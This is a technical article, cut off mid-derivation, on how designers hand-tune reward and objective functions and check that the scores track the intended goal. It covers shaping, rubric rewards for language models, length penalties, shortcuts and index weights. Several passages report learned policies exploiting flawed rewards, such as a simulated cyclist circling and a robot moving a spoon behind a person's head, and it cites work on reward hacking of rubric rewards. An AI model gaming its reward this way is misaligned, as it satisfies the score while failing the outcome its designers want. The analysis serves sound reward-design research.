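# Hand-tuned objective functions and how to check that their scores make sense

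## What is an objective function, and how is one tuned by hand?

An objective function is a rule that gives each outcome or behaviour a number, so that a person or program can search for the one with the highest number. Engineers write objective functions to train walking robots, plan the movements of vehicles and adjust language models. In planning and control, they usually reverse the sign and minimise the result, which is called a cost function. Some objectives come directly from the problem, such as the number of games a chess program wins. For many others, a designer combines several measurements into a formula and adjusts the numbers in it until the results look right.

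Driving has no ready-made objective. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) list the factors that determine how good a drive is: progress to the destination, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passenger's experience and effects on everyone outside the car. A designer has to measure each factor and combine them into a single number. Passengers, manufacturers and pedestrians may disagree about how to trade one factor off against another.

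Take a self-driving taxi on a trip across town. The people concerned want a safe, legal, comfortable and reasonably quick trip. That is the intended outcome, whether or not anyone can measure it. A task metric is a measurement of the intended outcome that people trust, such as whether the taxi arrived without a collision. The policy is the rule by which the software chooses how to steer and brake in each situation, and one complete drive under that policy is a trajectory. A reward function is an objective that scores single steps of the drive, and the sum of those scores is the return:

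G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, collects rewards and adjusts its policy to raise its average return, which is the sum of the rewards weighted by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. When γ is below 1, later rewards count for less. The rewards are the program's only information about the intended outcome, so even a flawless training algorithm is limited by the reward function.

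### The constants

Suppose the designer of the taxi starts with this score for a drive:

score = 1.0 × kilometres of progress − 0.5 × harsh stops − 20 × collisions

The numbers 1.0, 0.5 and 20 are weights, which set how much of one quantity offsets another. Here one collision cancels 20 kilometres of progress, a trade few passengers would accept if they saw it stated. The word "harsh" implies a threshold, such as a deceleration of 3 metres per second squared, below which a stop is not penalized.

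Two further kinds of constant appear when the designer wants the system to stay close to some value. The value is the target, and a scale sets how quickly the score drops as the system misses it. *FT-WBC* (2026), which trains legged robots to walk and handle objects, has a typical term of this kind:

exp(−‖c − v‖² / σ²)

Here c is the commanded velocity (the target), v is the robot's actual velocity, and σ is the scale, set at 0.25. The term equals 1 when the robot moves exactly as commanded and falls to about 0.02 when it is off by 0.5 metres per second. *Bridging the Gap* (2026), another paper on legged robots, uses the same formula with σ at 0.5, so the same error gives about 0.37. The larger σ therefore rewards the robot for gradually reducing a large error, while the smaller σ gives almost no reward until the robot is already close to the target.

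An offset is a fixed amount added to the score. It doesn't change the ranking of drives that have the same number of steps. If drives can end at different times, a positive offset on every step rewards lasting longer, and a negative one rewards finishing sooner. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a simulated walker as its example of manual reward design. The walker gets a reward of this sort for survival, along with a reward for forward movement and a penalty for control effort.

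Real objectives have many such numbers. For a four-legged robot that imitates recorded motion, *Multi-Domain Motion Embedding* (2025) lists five tracking terms, each with its own weight and scale, and the scales range from 0.01 to 2.0. The numbers also vary between machines. *Bridging the Gap* weights forward speed at 1.5 and turning at 0.75 for three four-legged robots, but uses 1.0 and 2.0 for a humanoid, the Unitree G1. Turning therefore has half the weight of forward speed on the four-legged robots and twice its weight on the humanoid, though the task for both is to move as commanded.

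### The tuning loop

The designer begins by writing a weighted sum. The sum in *Learning to Walk With Less* (2025) combines task terms for following the commanded motion with style terms that discourage bouncing, large joint torques and abrupt changes of action. The designer then trains a system on the sum or, if nothing needs training, uses it to score a set of examples. The designer looks at the results, decides what seems wrong, changes a constant and repeats the process. The runs or examples the designer looks at along the way are the tuning set. The designer stops when satisfied with the results, a judgement that may rest on a task metric or only on an impression.

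*Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026) logs this loop in unusual detail, because an AI agent did the engineer's part and recorded its successive experiments on a four-legged robot. One run ended with a mean reward of 116.3 and a velocity error of 0.29. The agent raised the two tracking weights from 5.0 and 2.5 to 7.0 and 3.5, and the error fell to 0.27. After changes to the penalties and to the term for a regular gait, a run reached a reward of 153.0 and an error of 0.266, the best so far. Using a gait weight of 0.25 instead of 0.5 gave an error of 0.272. Then a run with higher tracking weights raised the reward to 174.1, but the error worsened to 0.282. The reward had grown largely because its weights were larger. Whoever tunes the constants therefore can't compare versions by their own scores and needs a measure whose definition doesn't change with the constants,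 such as the velocity error here.

Designers often pick the first values without much deliberation. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched 30 people with reinforcement learning experience write rewards for a small grid world. The goal was for a simulated creature to spend as much time fed as possible, but it could eat only when it was not thirsty. The reward had four constants, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not. One participant gave the worst state −1 and the best state 1, chose −0.25 for a third, and for the last said, "I'll just assign some arbitrary small value." Participants tried an average of 4.1 different reward functions in a one-hour session.

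Tuning by hand is common. In a separate survey of 24 expert practitioners by Booth and colleagues, 92% reported using trial and error to design their most recent reward function. Knox and colleagues wrote to the researchers behind ten papers on reinforcement learning for driving. Eight described how they had arrived at their rewards, and all eight had written a linear sum and then adjusted its weights or terms by hand until the system learned a satisfying policy. Both samples are small and the two studies share several authors, so neither figure is a precise estimate for the field. The results agree, though, and few people would have a motive to claim trial and error if they had used a more principled method.

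Knox and colleagues accept changing a reward when watching the system has taught the designer something about what a good outcome is. They also accept tuning extra rewards that the designer keeps separate from the true objective. But they object to changing the problem statement because one particular solution was doing badly at it.

### Why designers leave the task metric

Trusted task metrics are often sparse, which makes them hard to train on directly. A taxi that makes ten decisions a second for twenty minutes makes 12,000 decisions, but "arrived without a collision" gives one number for all of them. An untrained policy will almost never arrive, so nearly every early drive scores zero and the training algorithm can't distinguish slightly better drives from slightly worse ones. Designers therefore use a dense reward, which gives a number at every step, such as a little for each metre closer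 to the destination and a small deduction for drifting from the middle of the lane.

In reward shaping, a designer adds extra reward, on top of the true objective, for behaviour thought to lead to the goal. People do this even when they don't need to. In the grid-world study, 97% of participants shaped their rewards even though every available algorithm could learn from the sparse task metric alone.

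Shaping can change which policy is best. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides, gives the example of a bicycle on a track of four positions leading to a goal. Each move scores −1 and reaching the goal scores 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for each move towards the goal. A forward move now scores 2 and a backward move still scores −1, so a rider who goes back and forth gains 1 per round trip and, with no time limit, can score more that way than by reaching the goal. Klassen also quotes a real case from 1998, in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for driving towards a goal but did not punish it for driving away. The cyclist rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

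The paper behind those slides has a repair. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, let the designer give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might be higher the closer the taxi is to its destination. A move from state s to state s′ then earns

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where r is the original reward. Moves towards the goal gain potential and moves away give it back. With potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the bicycle track (and no discount), a move back costs 4, and the round trip loses 2, exactly as it did before any shaping.

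The same cancellation works for a trajectory of any length. Add up the extra terms over N steps, and each potential in between occurs once with a plus and once with a minus, which leaves

shaped return = original return + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The agent's actions don't change the potential of the starting state s₀, so it doesn't affect which policy is best. The potential of the final state s_N can affect this if runs can end in different states. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two possible endings, one with reward 0 and potential 1,000, the other with reward 100 and potential 10. After shaping, they are worth 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the ending with reward 0 scores higher whenever γ is above about 0.1, which covers nearly every value used in practice. Setting the potential to zero in whatever state a run ends prevents this.

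When that condition is met, the best policy under the shaped reward is also the best under the original one. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward may change the best policy, unless the designer can assume more about the environment. Ad hoc shaping therefore has no such guarantee, though it may do no harm. In driving, for example, a penalty for changing lanes could discourage a lane change needed to avoid a swerving car. Even potential-based shaping only preserves the best policy under the original reward r, so if r gets the intended outcome wrong, the shaped reward does too.

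### The rubric reward

For language models the commonest hand-built objective now is a checklist. A program can check the answer to a sum but not the quality of medical advice, so the designer writes a rubric, a list of criteria with weights, and a second language model acts as judge and marks each criterion as met or not met. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the resulting reward as a weighted sum, and *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) still treats summing or averaging as the default. In the version that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) sets out, criteria for bad behaviour have negative weights:

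reward = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of the positive weights)

Any result below 0 becomes 0.

Suppose a parent writes that their baby has a fever, and the rubric checks whether the answer does three things: states clearly when the baby needs urgent care (+8), advises giving fluids (+2), and recommends aspirin, which doctors advise against for small children (−5). The positive weights add up to 10. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a slightly different formula, which also gives credit for each penalty avoided and divides by the sum of the absolute weights, which is 15 here.

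| Answer | Points | Standard formula | With credit for avoided penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent care and fluids | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Urgent care only | 8 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Urgent care, fluids and aspirin | 5 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Fluids only | 2 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| Nothing at all | 0 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| Fluids and aspirin | −3 | 0.00 | 0.13 |

Under the standard formula, an answer that recommends aspirin gets the same score as a blank page, because the formula cuts scores off at zero. The other formula gives them different scores, but it gives a blank page a third of the full reward. Both columns use the same weights, so a reader who checked only the weights would miss these differences.

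People often set the weights by judging how much each criterion matters. For *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used language models to write a separate rubric of 7 to 20 items for each of some 40,000 medical and scientific prompts and to label every item by importance. For one version of their reward, they assigned each label a number by hand: 1.0 for essential items, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls avoided. These four numbers set the weights of several hundred thousand criteria. Gunjal and colleagues concede that explicit weights can be difficult to tune, and they got their strongest results overall from a version in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one overall grade. That version needs no hand-set weights, but the trade-offs are made inside the judge and can't be inspected.

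Others keep the numbers and add to them. *RUBAS* (2026), a rubric reward for the safety of AI agents, uses weights between 0 and 3. Its designers chose them through an ablation study, training several variants and comparing the results. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the whole reward to zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more essential criteria are only partly met. These papers use the same tuning loop and threshold as the earlier examples, but the measurements come from a judge model instead of a velocity sensor.

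A finished objective of either kind usually reaches its users as a table of constants, without the runs that led the designer to choose 0.7 over 0.5. Anyone who means to rely on it needs to know whether the constants reflect the designer's idea of a good outcome or the quirks of the examples, simulator and training algorithm the designer happened to use. They also need to know whether the score and the intended outcome rise together.

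## How can a few constants end up describing the dataset instead of the goal?

A designer adjusts the constants while looking at the tuning set, so the constants always depend on it to some extent. This can go wrong in two ways. In the first, called memorisation, the constants fit accidents of individual examples. Suppose one bad summary in the tuning set happens to be 83 words long, and the designer raises the minimum length from 80 words to 85 to catch it. There is no reason to expect the new threshold to do better on other summaries. In the second, the constants fit a property of the whole tuning set that has nothing to do with the goal, such as its average, its spread or a correlation between two measurements. Machine learning researchers call a feature of this kind a shortcut.

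Designers usually check for such problems with a held-out set of examples they didn't look at during tuning. This check catches memorisation but can miss a shortcut completely. That matters for hand-tuned objectives because their small number of constants protects them fairly well against memorisation but not at all against shortcuts.

### One number can store a whole dataset

An objective with three constants may seem too simple to memorise anything. However, Boué (2019), in *Real numbers, data science and chaos*, fits any dataset with one constant, using this formula:

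f(x) = sin²(2^(xτ) · arcsin √α)

Here x is the position of a data point in the list (0, 1, 2 and so on), τ is the number of binary digits kept for each point, and α is the constant. By choosing different values of α, Boué makes the formula draw animal outlines, produce small colour images and reproduce a recording of a man saying "Hello world".

Boué first builds a simpler version without the sine, which shows how the trick works. This version writes each data point as a binary fraction, keeps the first τ digits after the point, and joins all the digits into one long number. With τ = 2, the points 0.75, 0.25 and 0.50 become 0.11, 0.01 and 0.10 in binary, so the joined number is 0.110110, or 0.84375 in decimal.

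The first two binary digits of 0.84375 give back the first point, 0.75. Multiplying by 4 shifts the digits two places left and gives 3.375. Dropping the whole-number part leaves 0.375, or 0.0110 in binary, and its first two digits give the second point, 0.25. Multiplying 0.375 by 4 gives 1.5, which leaves the third point, 0.50. The sine formula does the same thing with a smooth curve.

The constant α is therefore the dataset in a different notation. Storing a thousand points at 8 binary digits each takes an α with 8,000 binary digits, or about 2,400 decimal digits. Boué also stored 95 daily values of the S&P 500 in about 230 decimal digits. The formula reproduces those 95 values, but its predictions for later days are random numbers in the same range.

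So how much a constant can memorise depends on its precision, and the number of constants is a poor guide to it. Statistical learning theory looks instead at the capacity of a whole class of rules, which *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) describes as roughly how flexible the class is in fitting any possible sample. Boué's class is extremely flexible because α can have as many digits as the data require. A designer who writes a weight as 0.5 or 0.02 is using one significant digit.

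### How much can three coarse constants memorise?

A constant with two significant digits and a fixed decimal point can take 90 values, from 10 to 99, so three such constants allow 90³ = 729,000 different objectives.

Suppose the tuning set is made up of preference pairs, each of which is two outcomes with a judgement of which is better. Imagine that all 729,000 objectives are worthless and rank every pair by coin toss. The chance that a given one gets 20 pairs all right is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. The expected number that do so is

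729,000 / 2²⁰ ≈ 0.7

A designer who searched all the settings would therefore have a good chance of finding a worthless objective that ranks every pair correctly. With 40 pairs, the expected number of such objectives is 729,000 / 2⁴⁰, or about 7 in 10 million. Neighbouring settings will rank many pairs alike, but this doesn't change the expected number, because expectations add whether or not the objectives are independent.

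We can also do this count in bits. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* explains a measure of complexity that approaches log M for a finite list of M distinguishable models and a large sample. The base-2 logarithm of 729,000 is about 19.5, so the three constants can hold about 19.5 bits of information, while Boué's α for a thousand points holds 8,000. The answer to each pair (left or right) is one bit, so the limit is about 20 pairs. The true figure is a little lower because some settings aren't distinguishable. For example, if the constants are all weights, doubling every one of them leaves every ranking unchanged.

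A fair defence of small objectives is that a few coarse constants cannot memorise a large dataset. If an objective with three two-digit constants ranks several hundred pairs correctly, quirks of individual pairs can't explain the result.

The defence is weaker when the agreement is imperfect. About 810 of the 729,000 coin-tossing objectives would get at least 30 of 40 pairs right, so 75% agreement on 40 pairs is poor evidence if the designer searched widely. With 100 pairs, the expected number that reach 75% falls to about 0.2. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, gives a general bound. If a designer picks one of M objectives after looking at m independently drawn pairs, then with 95% probability its accuracy on those pairs is within

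√( ln(40M) / 2m )

of its accuracy on new pairs from the same source. For 729,000 objectives this is 29 percentage points with 100 pairs and 9 points with 1,000. These are worst-case figures, and the actual gap is usually much smaller.

The count also has to include everything the designer chose. If the designer picked the three terms from thirty candidates, there were 4,060 possible combinations, which raises the number of objectives to about 3 billion. The robot objective mentioned earlier has ten constants, a weight and a scale for each of its five tracking terms. At two digits per constant, there are so many settings that if each one judged pairs by coin toss, about one would get all 65 pairs right. In practice, people who tune by hand try far fewer settings, so the counts overstate the danger. But many also tune on only a handful of examples, and even three constants are too many for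 so few.

All of this assumes that new examples come from the same source as the old ones. Sterkenburg and colleagues call this a substantial "uniformity of nature" assumption. They don't dispute it, since their paper is about a different puzzle. For a hand-tuned objective, though, it is often the assumption that fails.

### Constants that record the source

Consider an invented example. A designer wants to score summaries of short news reports. Coverage is the share of a report's main points that the summary includes, from 0 to 1. In the tuning set, the good summaries have a mean length of 120 words and most of the bad ones are much shorter. After some adjustment the designer settles on

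S = coverage − 0.02 × |length − 120|

The table applies this score to two summaries from the tuning set and two summaries of long reports, which need about 300 words.

| Source | Summary | Coverage | Words | Length penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning set | Good | 0.80 | 125 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Tuning set | Bad | 0.60 | 60 | 1.20 | −0.60 |
| Long reports | Good | 0.95 | 300 | 3.60 | −2.65 |
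| Long reports | Poor | 0.30 | 120 | 0.00 | 0.30 |

On the tuning set, the good summary scores 1.30 higher than the bad one, but only 0.20 of that gap comes from coverage and the rest comes from length. On the long reports, the summary that leaves out most of the main points scores 2.95 higher than the other one.

A careful designer could easily choose constants that fit the dataset instead of the goal. With a length weight of 0.002, the two summaries from the tuning set score 0.79 and 0.48, a gap of 0.31. Raising the weight to 0.02 widens the gap to 1.30, and since most of the bad summaries in the set are short, it also separates most of the other pairs better. No example in the set reveals a problem with the change. Yet under the new weight, a 120-word summary that covers nothing scores 0, which is higher than a perfect 171-word summary can score.

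The constants 0.02 and 120 have three significant digits between them, too few for the designer to have memorised the reports, and they would work about as well on any other batch of short reports from the same agency. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines the problem by dividing the input into a core feature and a spurious one. During training, the spurious feature carries information about the right answer that the core feature lacks, but during deployment it carries none. Here, coverage is the core feature and distance from 120 words is the spurious one. Among short reports, a reader who already knew a summary's coverage could better guess whether it was good by also looking at its length. On long reports, length is misleading, because a 120-word summary has probably left something out.

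### Length penalties in reasoning models

Engineers face nearly the same problem when they train language models to reason more briefly. These models write out their working before they answer, often at great length, so many designers subtract a penalty from the score for each token (a word or part of one). The right size for the penalty depends on how much working a problem needs. Feng, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *PACE* that a model with 7 billion parameters used an average of 687 tokens on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and 12,977 on the 2025 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition.

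Feng and colleagues derive a limit on the penalty. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 − αL, where L is its length in tokens and α is now the penalty per token, and an empty wrong answer earns 0. The model gains from solving the problem only if 1 − αL is above 0, so α must be below 1/L when L is the length of the shortest correct solution.

Nobody knows those shortest lengths, but the averages can stand in for them. A designer who tuned on school arithmetic might choose α = 0.001. A correct answer of 687 tokens then gets a reward of 0.31, but one of 12,977 tokens gets about −12, so the model would do better to write nothing. A designer who tuned on the competition problems might choose 0.00007, which leaves the long answer a small positive reward. But the 687-token arithmetic answer could then double in length and lose only another 0.05. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) also notes that a fixed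 coefficient lenient enough for hard problems is often too lenient for easy ones.

Even if the averages include a lot of waste, the results in *PACE* suggest that removing it would not make the lengths the two sets need proportionally more similar. After Feng and colleagues trained the model to be brief, it used 309 tokens on GSM8K and 5,849 on AIME, with slightly higher accuracy on both. Responses on AIME were about 19 times as long as those on GSM8K both before and after the training.

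Experiments only partly support the derivation. Feng and colleagues trained a model with a uniform penalty and divided 500 mathematics problems by how often the model solved them. Accuracy stayed high on the easy problems and dropped sharply on the hard ones, as the derivation predicts. But when they tested an existing method with a uniform penalty, its accuracy fell by similar amounts on the harder AIME problems (from 38.6% to 33.3%) and the easier GSM8K problems (from 91.5% to 87.2%). So a uniform penalty can also remove working that easy problems need.

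Their remedy is to let the strength of the penalty depend on the problem. If ρ is the share of the model's attempts at a problem that are correct, they multiply the length penalty by

1 − cos(πρ/2)

This is 1 when every attempt succeeds, 0.29 when half do and 0 when none do. A similar fix for the summary score could be to make the target length rise with the number of main points in the report. Raising the target from 120 to 300 would only make the score fail on the short reports instead.

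### An objective with the dataset written into it

In the examples so far, the designer put a statistic of the data into the objective without quite intending to. Chemists have a well-known objective that includes such statistics openly. Penalized logP scores molecules for computer programs that design new ones. It starts from logP, which measures how much more readily a substance dissolves in an oily liquid than in water, and subtracts one term for difficulty of synthesis and another for large rings of atoms. *Grammars and reinforcement learning for molecule optimization* (2018) describes the usual scaling. One computes each of the three terms for every molecule in ZINC, a database of purchasable compounds, takes the mean and standard deviation, and uses them to normalise the terms before adding them up:

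score = (logP − μ₁)/σ₁ − (difficulty − μ₂)/σ₂ − (ring penalty − μ₃)/σ₃

The three means μ shift every score by the same amount, so they don't change the ranking. The standard deviations σ do affect the ranking, because they act as weights. If the molecules in the database had varied half as much in difficulty of synthesis, σ₂ would be half as large and difficulty would count twice as much, even though an easily made molecule would be no more valuable to a chemist.

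The scaling also makes the scores hard to compare. *Navigating Chemical Space with Latent Flows* (2024) lists three incompatible versions of the score in wide use. One doesn't normalise at all, and another counts the large rings instead of measuring the longest one.

The constants also don't make the objective a good guide to molecule design. *TRACE* (2026) notes that penalized logP is known to favour larger molecules, and caps molecules at 60 non-hydrogen atoms for every method in its comparison. It reports sizes for two of the methods, whose best molecules averaged 59.2 and 59.8 atoms. *Accelerating Bayesian Optimization for Biological Sequence Design with Denoising Autoencoders* (2022) calls plain logP a deeply flawed objective and says that the added terms don't fix the underlying problem. It also questions QED, a popular score for how drug-like a molecule is, because QED is a simple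 formula fitted to a small dataset to imitate chemists' rules of thumb.

### Why held-out examples from the same source don't reveal a shortcut

Suppose the designer of the summary score held out 500 more short reports from the same agency. The threshold of 85 words, chosen to catch one bad summary, would probably show no benefit on them, which would reveal the memorisation. The target of 120 words would still work as well as before, because the good summaries would again average about 120 words and most of the bad ones would again be short. A larger held-out set would only measure this success more precisely.

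*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) illustrates the problem with a toy task: telling pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the moons are smaller and the two shapes tend to appear in different places. A program can therefore tell them apart by shape, number of white pixels or location, and testing it on new pictures made the same way can't show which rule it uses. A standard neural network trained on these pictures learned to use location.

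The same thing happens with objectives learned from preference pairs. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained reward functions for three simulated robot tasks on 52,326 pairs. They then trained a policy on each learned reward and another on the true reward for comparison.

| Task | Held-out pairs ranked correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
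|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, most of the training runs brought the spoon to the mouth from the front, so a spoon that was further back was usually closer to the mouth. The learned reward therefore depended on how far back the spoon was, and the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head and even behind it. The held-out runs came from the same procedure, so they also contained few cases that could distinguish being further back from being closer to the mouth.

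In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) built the shortcut into the training data. A simulated robot arm had to pick up the larger of two cubes, and the larger cube was red in every training pair for this task. The learned reward ranked 98% of held-out pairs correctly, but only 54%, close to chance, when the colours were swapped. The accuracy of a version that worked from camera images fell from 83% to 17%, so it usually ranked the wrong cube higher. Accuracy fell less for placing a cube, from 100% to 83%, and hardly changed for pushing one.

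When Hwang and colleagues increased the number of pairs from 200 to 2,000 per task, the standard methods improved only marginally. Colour and size agreed in every pair, so more pairs like these couldn't show which one mattered. Stating the reason for each choice, namely that the cube was larger, helped more. A method that used these reasons reached 82% on the colour-swapped picking task.

These rewards were neural networks with far more capacity than three hand-set weights, so the percentages don't apply to hand-tuned objectives. Hand-tuned objectives can still fail for the same reason, because the pairs didn't contain the information needed to choose between colour and size. A designer who looked only at those pairs and gave redness a weight of 1.0 would also have matched every pair and then failed in the same way.

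Examples from a different source are a better test, but only if the shortcut fails there. A second news agency might also have a house style of 120 words. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) found this problem in question answering, where researchers often train a model on a dataset called SQuAD and test it on others. Most of the other datasets produced models that relied on SQuAD's shortcuts at least as much as a SQuAD-trained model did. The two exceptions, AdversarialQA and NewsQA, still led to significant reliance on three and four of the seven shortcuts examined, respectively. A model can therefore do well on data from a different source by using a shortcut that both sources share.

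A held-out set from the same source is still worth having because it takes little effort to set aside and reveals memorisation, provided the designer doesn't keep using it for tuning.

### When a dataset statistic belongs in an objective

Constants taken from a sample are sometimes justified. Suppose the taxi company asks several hundred passengers to rate a series of stops, finds that most of them call a stop uncomfortable when the deceleration exceeds 3 metres per second squared, and uses that figure as its threshold for a harsh stop. The threshold is a statistic of a sample, but passengers' comfort is part of the intended outcome, and next year's passengers will probably feel much the same. If the company also began carrying hospital patients, it would have to measure again.

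The summary score could use 120 words because the editor prints every summary in a box that holds 120 words. The number is then part of the goal, and a 300-word summary deserves a low score however complete it is. But 120 could also be the average length of some old examples, and the formula alone doesn't show which it is. A designer can find out by asking whether the number should change if the tuning set were different and the goal were the same. It should change if it's an average, but not if it's the size of the box.

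Even in a stable population, an average is a sensible target only if the good outcomes are close to it. If half of an agency's reports need a 60-word summary and half need a 180-word one, the mean is 120 words, but every ideal summary misses that target by 60 words and loses 1.20.

Statistics are less risky when the program recomputes them for each new case. For each question, for instance, Feng and colleagues have the model give several answers, then subtract the mean of those answers' rewards from each reward and divide by their standard deviation. This doesn't change the order of the answers. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) points out that only differences between rewards for the same question matter in this kind of training, so adding a constant to every reward has no effect. The size of the length penalty still matters, because it changes those differences.

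The standard deviations in penalized logP are a reasonable way to put three quantities with different units on a common scale, as long as the molecules resemble those in ZINC. But they also set how much extra difficulty of synthesis a given gain in logP can offset, and that trade-off reflects how much the compounds in ZINC vary rather than a chemist's judgement.

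## Does a weight have the influence its designer meant it to have?

In penalized logP, the standard deviations act as weights, although chemists included them only to put three quantities on a common scale. Even when a designer chooses a weight deliberately, the component can have far more or far less influence on the ranking than the weight suggests. This actual influence, the component's effective weight, depends on the written weight, how much the component varies in the data and how closely it is correlated with the other components.

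### Spread

Suppose an editor scores summaries for accuracy and readability, each from 0 to 1, and considers the two equally important:

score = 0.5 × accuracy + 0.5 × readability

Nearly all the summaries are accurate, so accuracy has a standard deviation of only 0.05, while readability has one of 0.30. If the two are uncorrelated, the variance of the score is the sum of a part from each criterion, and each part is the squared weight times the squared standard deviation:

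accuracy: 0.5² × 0.05² = 0.000625

readability: 0.5² × 0.30² = 0.0225

Accuracy therefore accounts for 2.7% of the variance of the score and readability for 97.3%. If both are normally distributed, the score ranks about 95% of randomly chosen pairs of summaries in the same order as readability alone. It agrees with accuracy alone on about 55% of pairs, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A summary with an accuracy of 0.80, one of the worst in the set, scores higher than one with an accuracy of 0.95 if its readability is 0.70 and the other's is 0.50.

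Weights of 6/7 for accuracy and 1/7 for readability would give the two equal influence, but whether that is an improvement depends on what the editor meant by 0.5. Weights always set an exact exchange rate between criteria. At 0.5 each, a tenth of a point of accuracy offsets a tenth of a point of readability, whatever the data look like. If the editor wants that trade, the original weights are right, and accuracy has little influence simply because the summaries hardly differ in it. The original weights are wrong if the editor wants accuracy to decide the ranking as often as readability does. Designers who turn a label like "essential" or "important" into a number often haven't said whether they mean an exchange rate or a share of influence.

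As with penalized logP, these shares depend on the data. If accuracy also had a standard deviation of 0.30, the same two weights would give the criteria equal influence.

### Correlation

Components with equal weights can have unequal influence on the total, even when they are on the same scale, because correlated components reinforce one another. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2013), in *Ratings and rankings*, give the example of a university dean who scores staff on publications, teaching and administrative work, with a weight of one third each. All three scores have the same variance. Teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 with each other and none with publications. The squared correlation with the total score is then 0.66 for both teaching and administration, and 0.23 for publications. On this measure, teaching has about three times the influence of publications, despite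 having the same weight.

To measure influence in real indices, Paruolo and colleagues use Karl Pearson's correlation ratio. For life expectancy in an index of countries, one would take the countries with a given life expectancy, average their index scores, and repeat this for every other value. The correlation ratio is the variance of these averages divided by the variance of all the scores:

S = V(E(y | x)) / V(y)

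Here y is the index score, x is the component, E(y | x) is the average score at a given value of x, and V is the variance. The ratio is 1 if the component alone determines the score, and 0 if the average score is the same at every value of the component. It is also the fraction of the variance that would disappear, on average, if the component were held fixed. Few countries have exactly the same life expectancy, so in practice analysts estimate the averages by fitting a smooth curve.

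When the curve is a straight line, S equals the squared correlation between the component and the score. When the components are also uncorrelated, S equals the share of variance in the editor's example. When the components are correlated, the ratios can add up to more than 1, because several components can account for the same variance.

### Stated and measured importance

Paruolo and colleagues tested six published indices: the 2009 and 2010 versions of the United Nations' Human Development Index, two university league tables, an index of African governance and an index of sustainability. The table gives their results for the 2009 Human Development Index, based on 142 countries, and the 2008 league table of the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, based on 400 universities. The last column shows each ratio divided by the sum of the ratios for that index, so that it can be compared with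 the stated weight.

| Index | Component | Stated weight | Correlation ratio | Share of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human development | Life expectancy | 33% | 0.80 | 25% |
| | Adult literacy | 22% | 0.78 | 24% |
| | School and college enrolment | 11% | 0.81 | 25% |
| | GDP per person | 33% | 0.84 | 26% |
| Universities | Opinion of academics | 40% | 0.81 | 36% |
| | Opinion of employers | 10% | 0.54 | 24% |
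| | Staff per student | 20% | 0.21 | 9% |
| | Citations per staff member | 20% | 0.38 | 17% |
| | International staff | 5% | 0.12 | 5% |
| | International students | 5% | 0.16 | 7% |

In the development index, enrolment has a third of the weight of life expectancy but the same measured importance. The correlations between the four components range from 0.70 to 0.81, so a country that does well on one usually does well on the rest. Paruolo and colleagues describe the weights in such a case as "little more than cosmetic". In the league table, the measured importance of employers' opinions is more than twice their stated weight, while that of the number of staff per student, the main measure of teaching, is less than half its stated weight.

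The size of these gaps depends partly on the measure. The correlation ratio is a squared quantity, so even when components are uncorrelated and on a common scale, one with twice the weight of another has four times the ratio. Taking square roots removes this effect. The number of staff per student then has 51% of the influence of academics' opinions, close to the 50% that the weights imply, but employers' opinions have 82%, when the weights imply 25%. The finding about employers' opinions therefore depends less on the choice of measure than the finding about staff per student.

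The weights in the 2010 development index match the components' influence much better. Its three components have equal weights and similar ratios of 0.84, 0.87 and 0.90. The sustainability index has the largest gap. Its components "sustainable use of resources" and "sustainable world" both have a weight of 2/7, but their ratios are 0.64 and 0.06. Some components of that index have strong negative correlations, so a country that scores high on one tends to score low on another.

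### Why the intended importance may be out of reach

A designer who finds a gap might try to close it by changing the weights. Paruolo and colleagues calculated the weights that would make the squared correlations match the stated importance. For four of the five indices they tried this on, at least one weight had to be negative. The exception was the sustainability index, which would need a weight of 0.41 for "sustainable world" instead of 2/7.

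Two components are enough to show why. Suppose they are on the same scale and have a correlation of ρ, and call their weights w₁ and w₂. The correlations of the two components with the score are in the ratio

(second) / (first) = (ρw₁ + w₂) / (w₁ + ρw₂)

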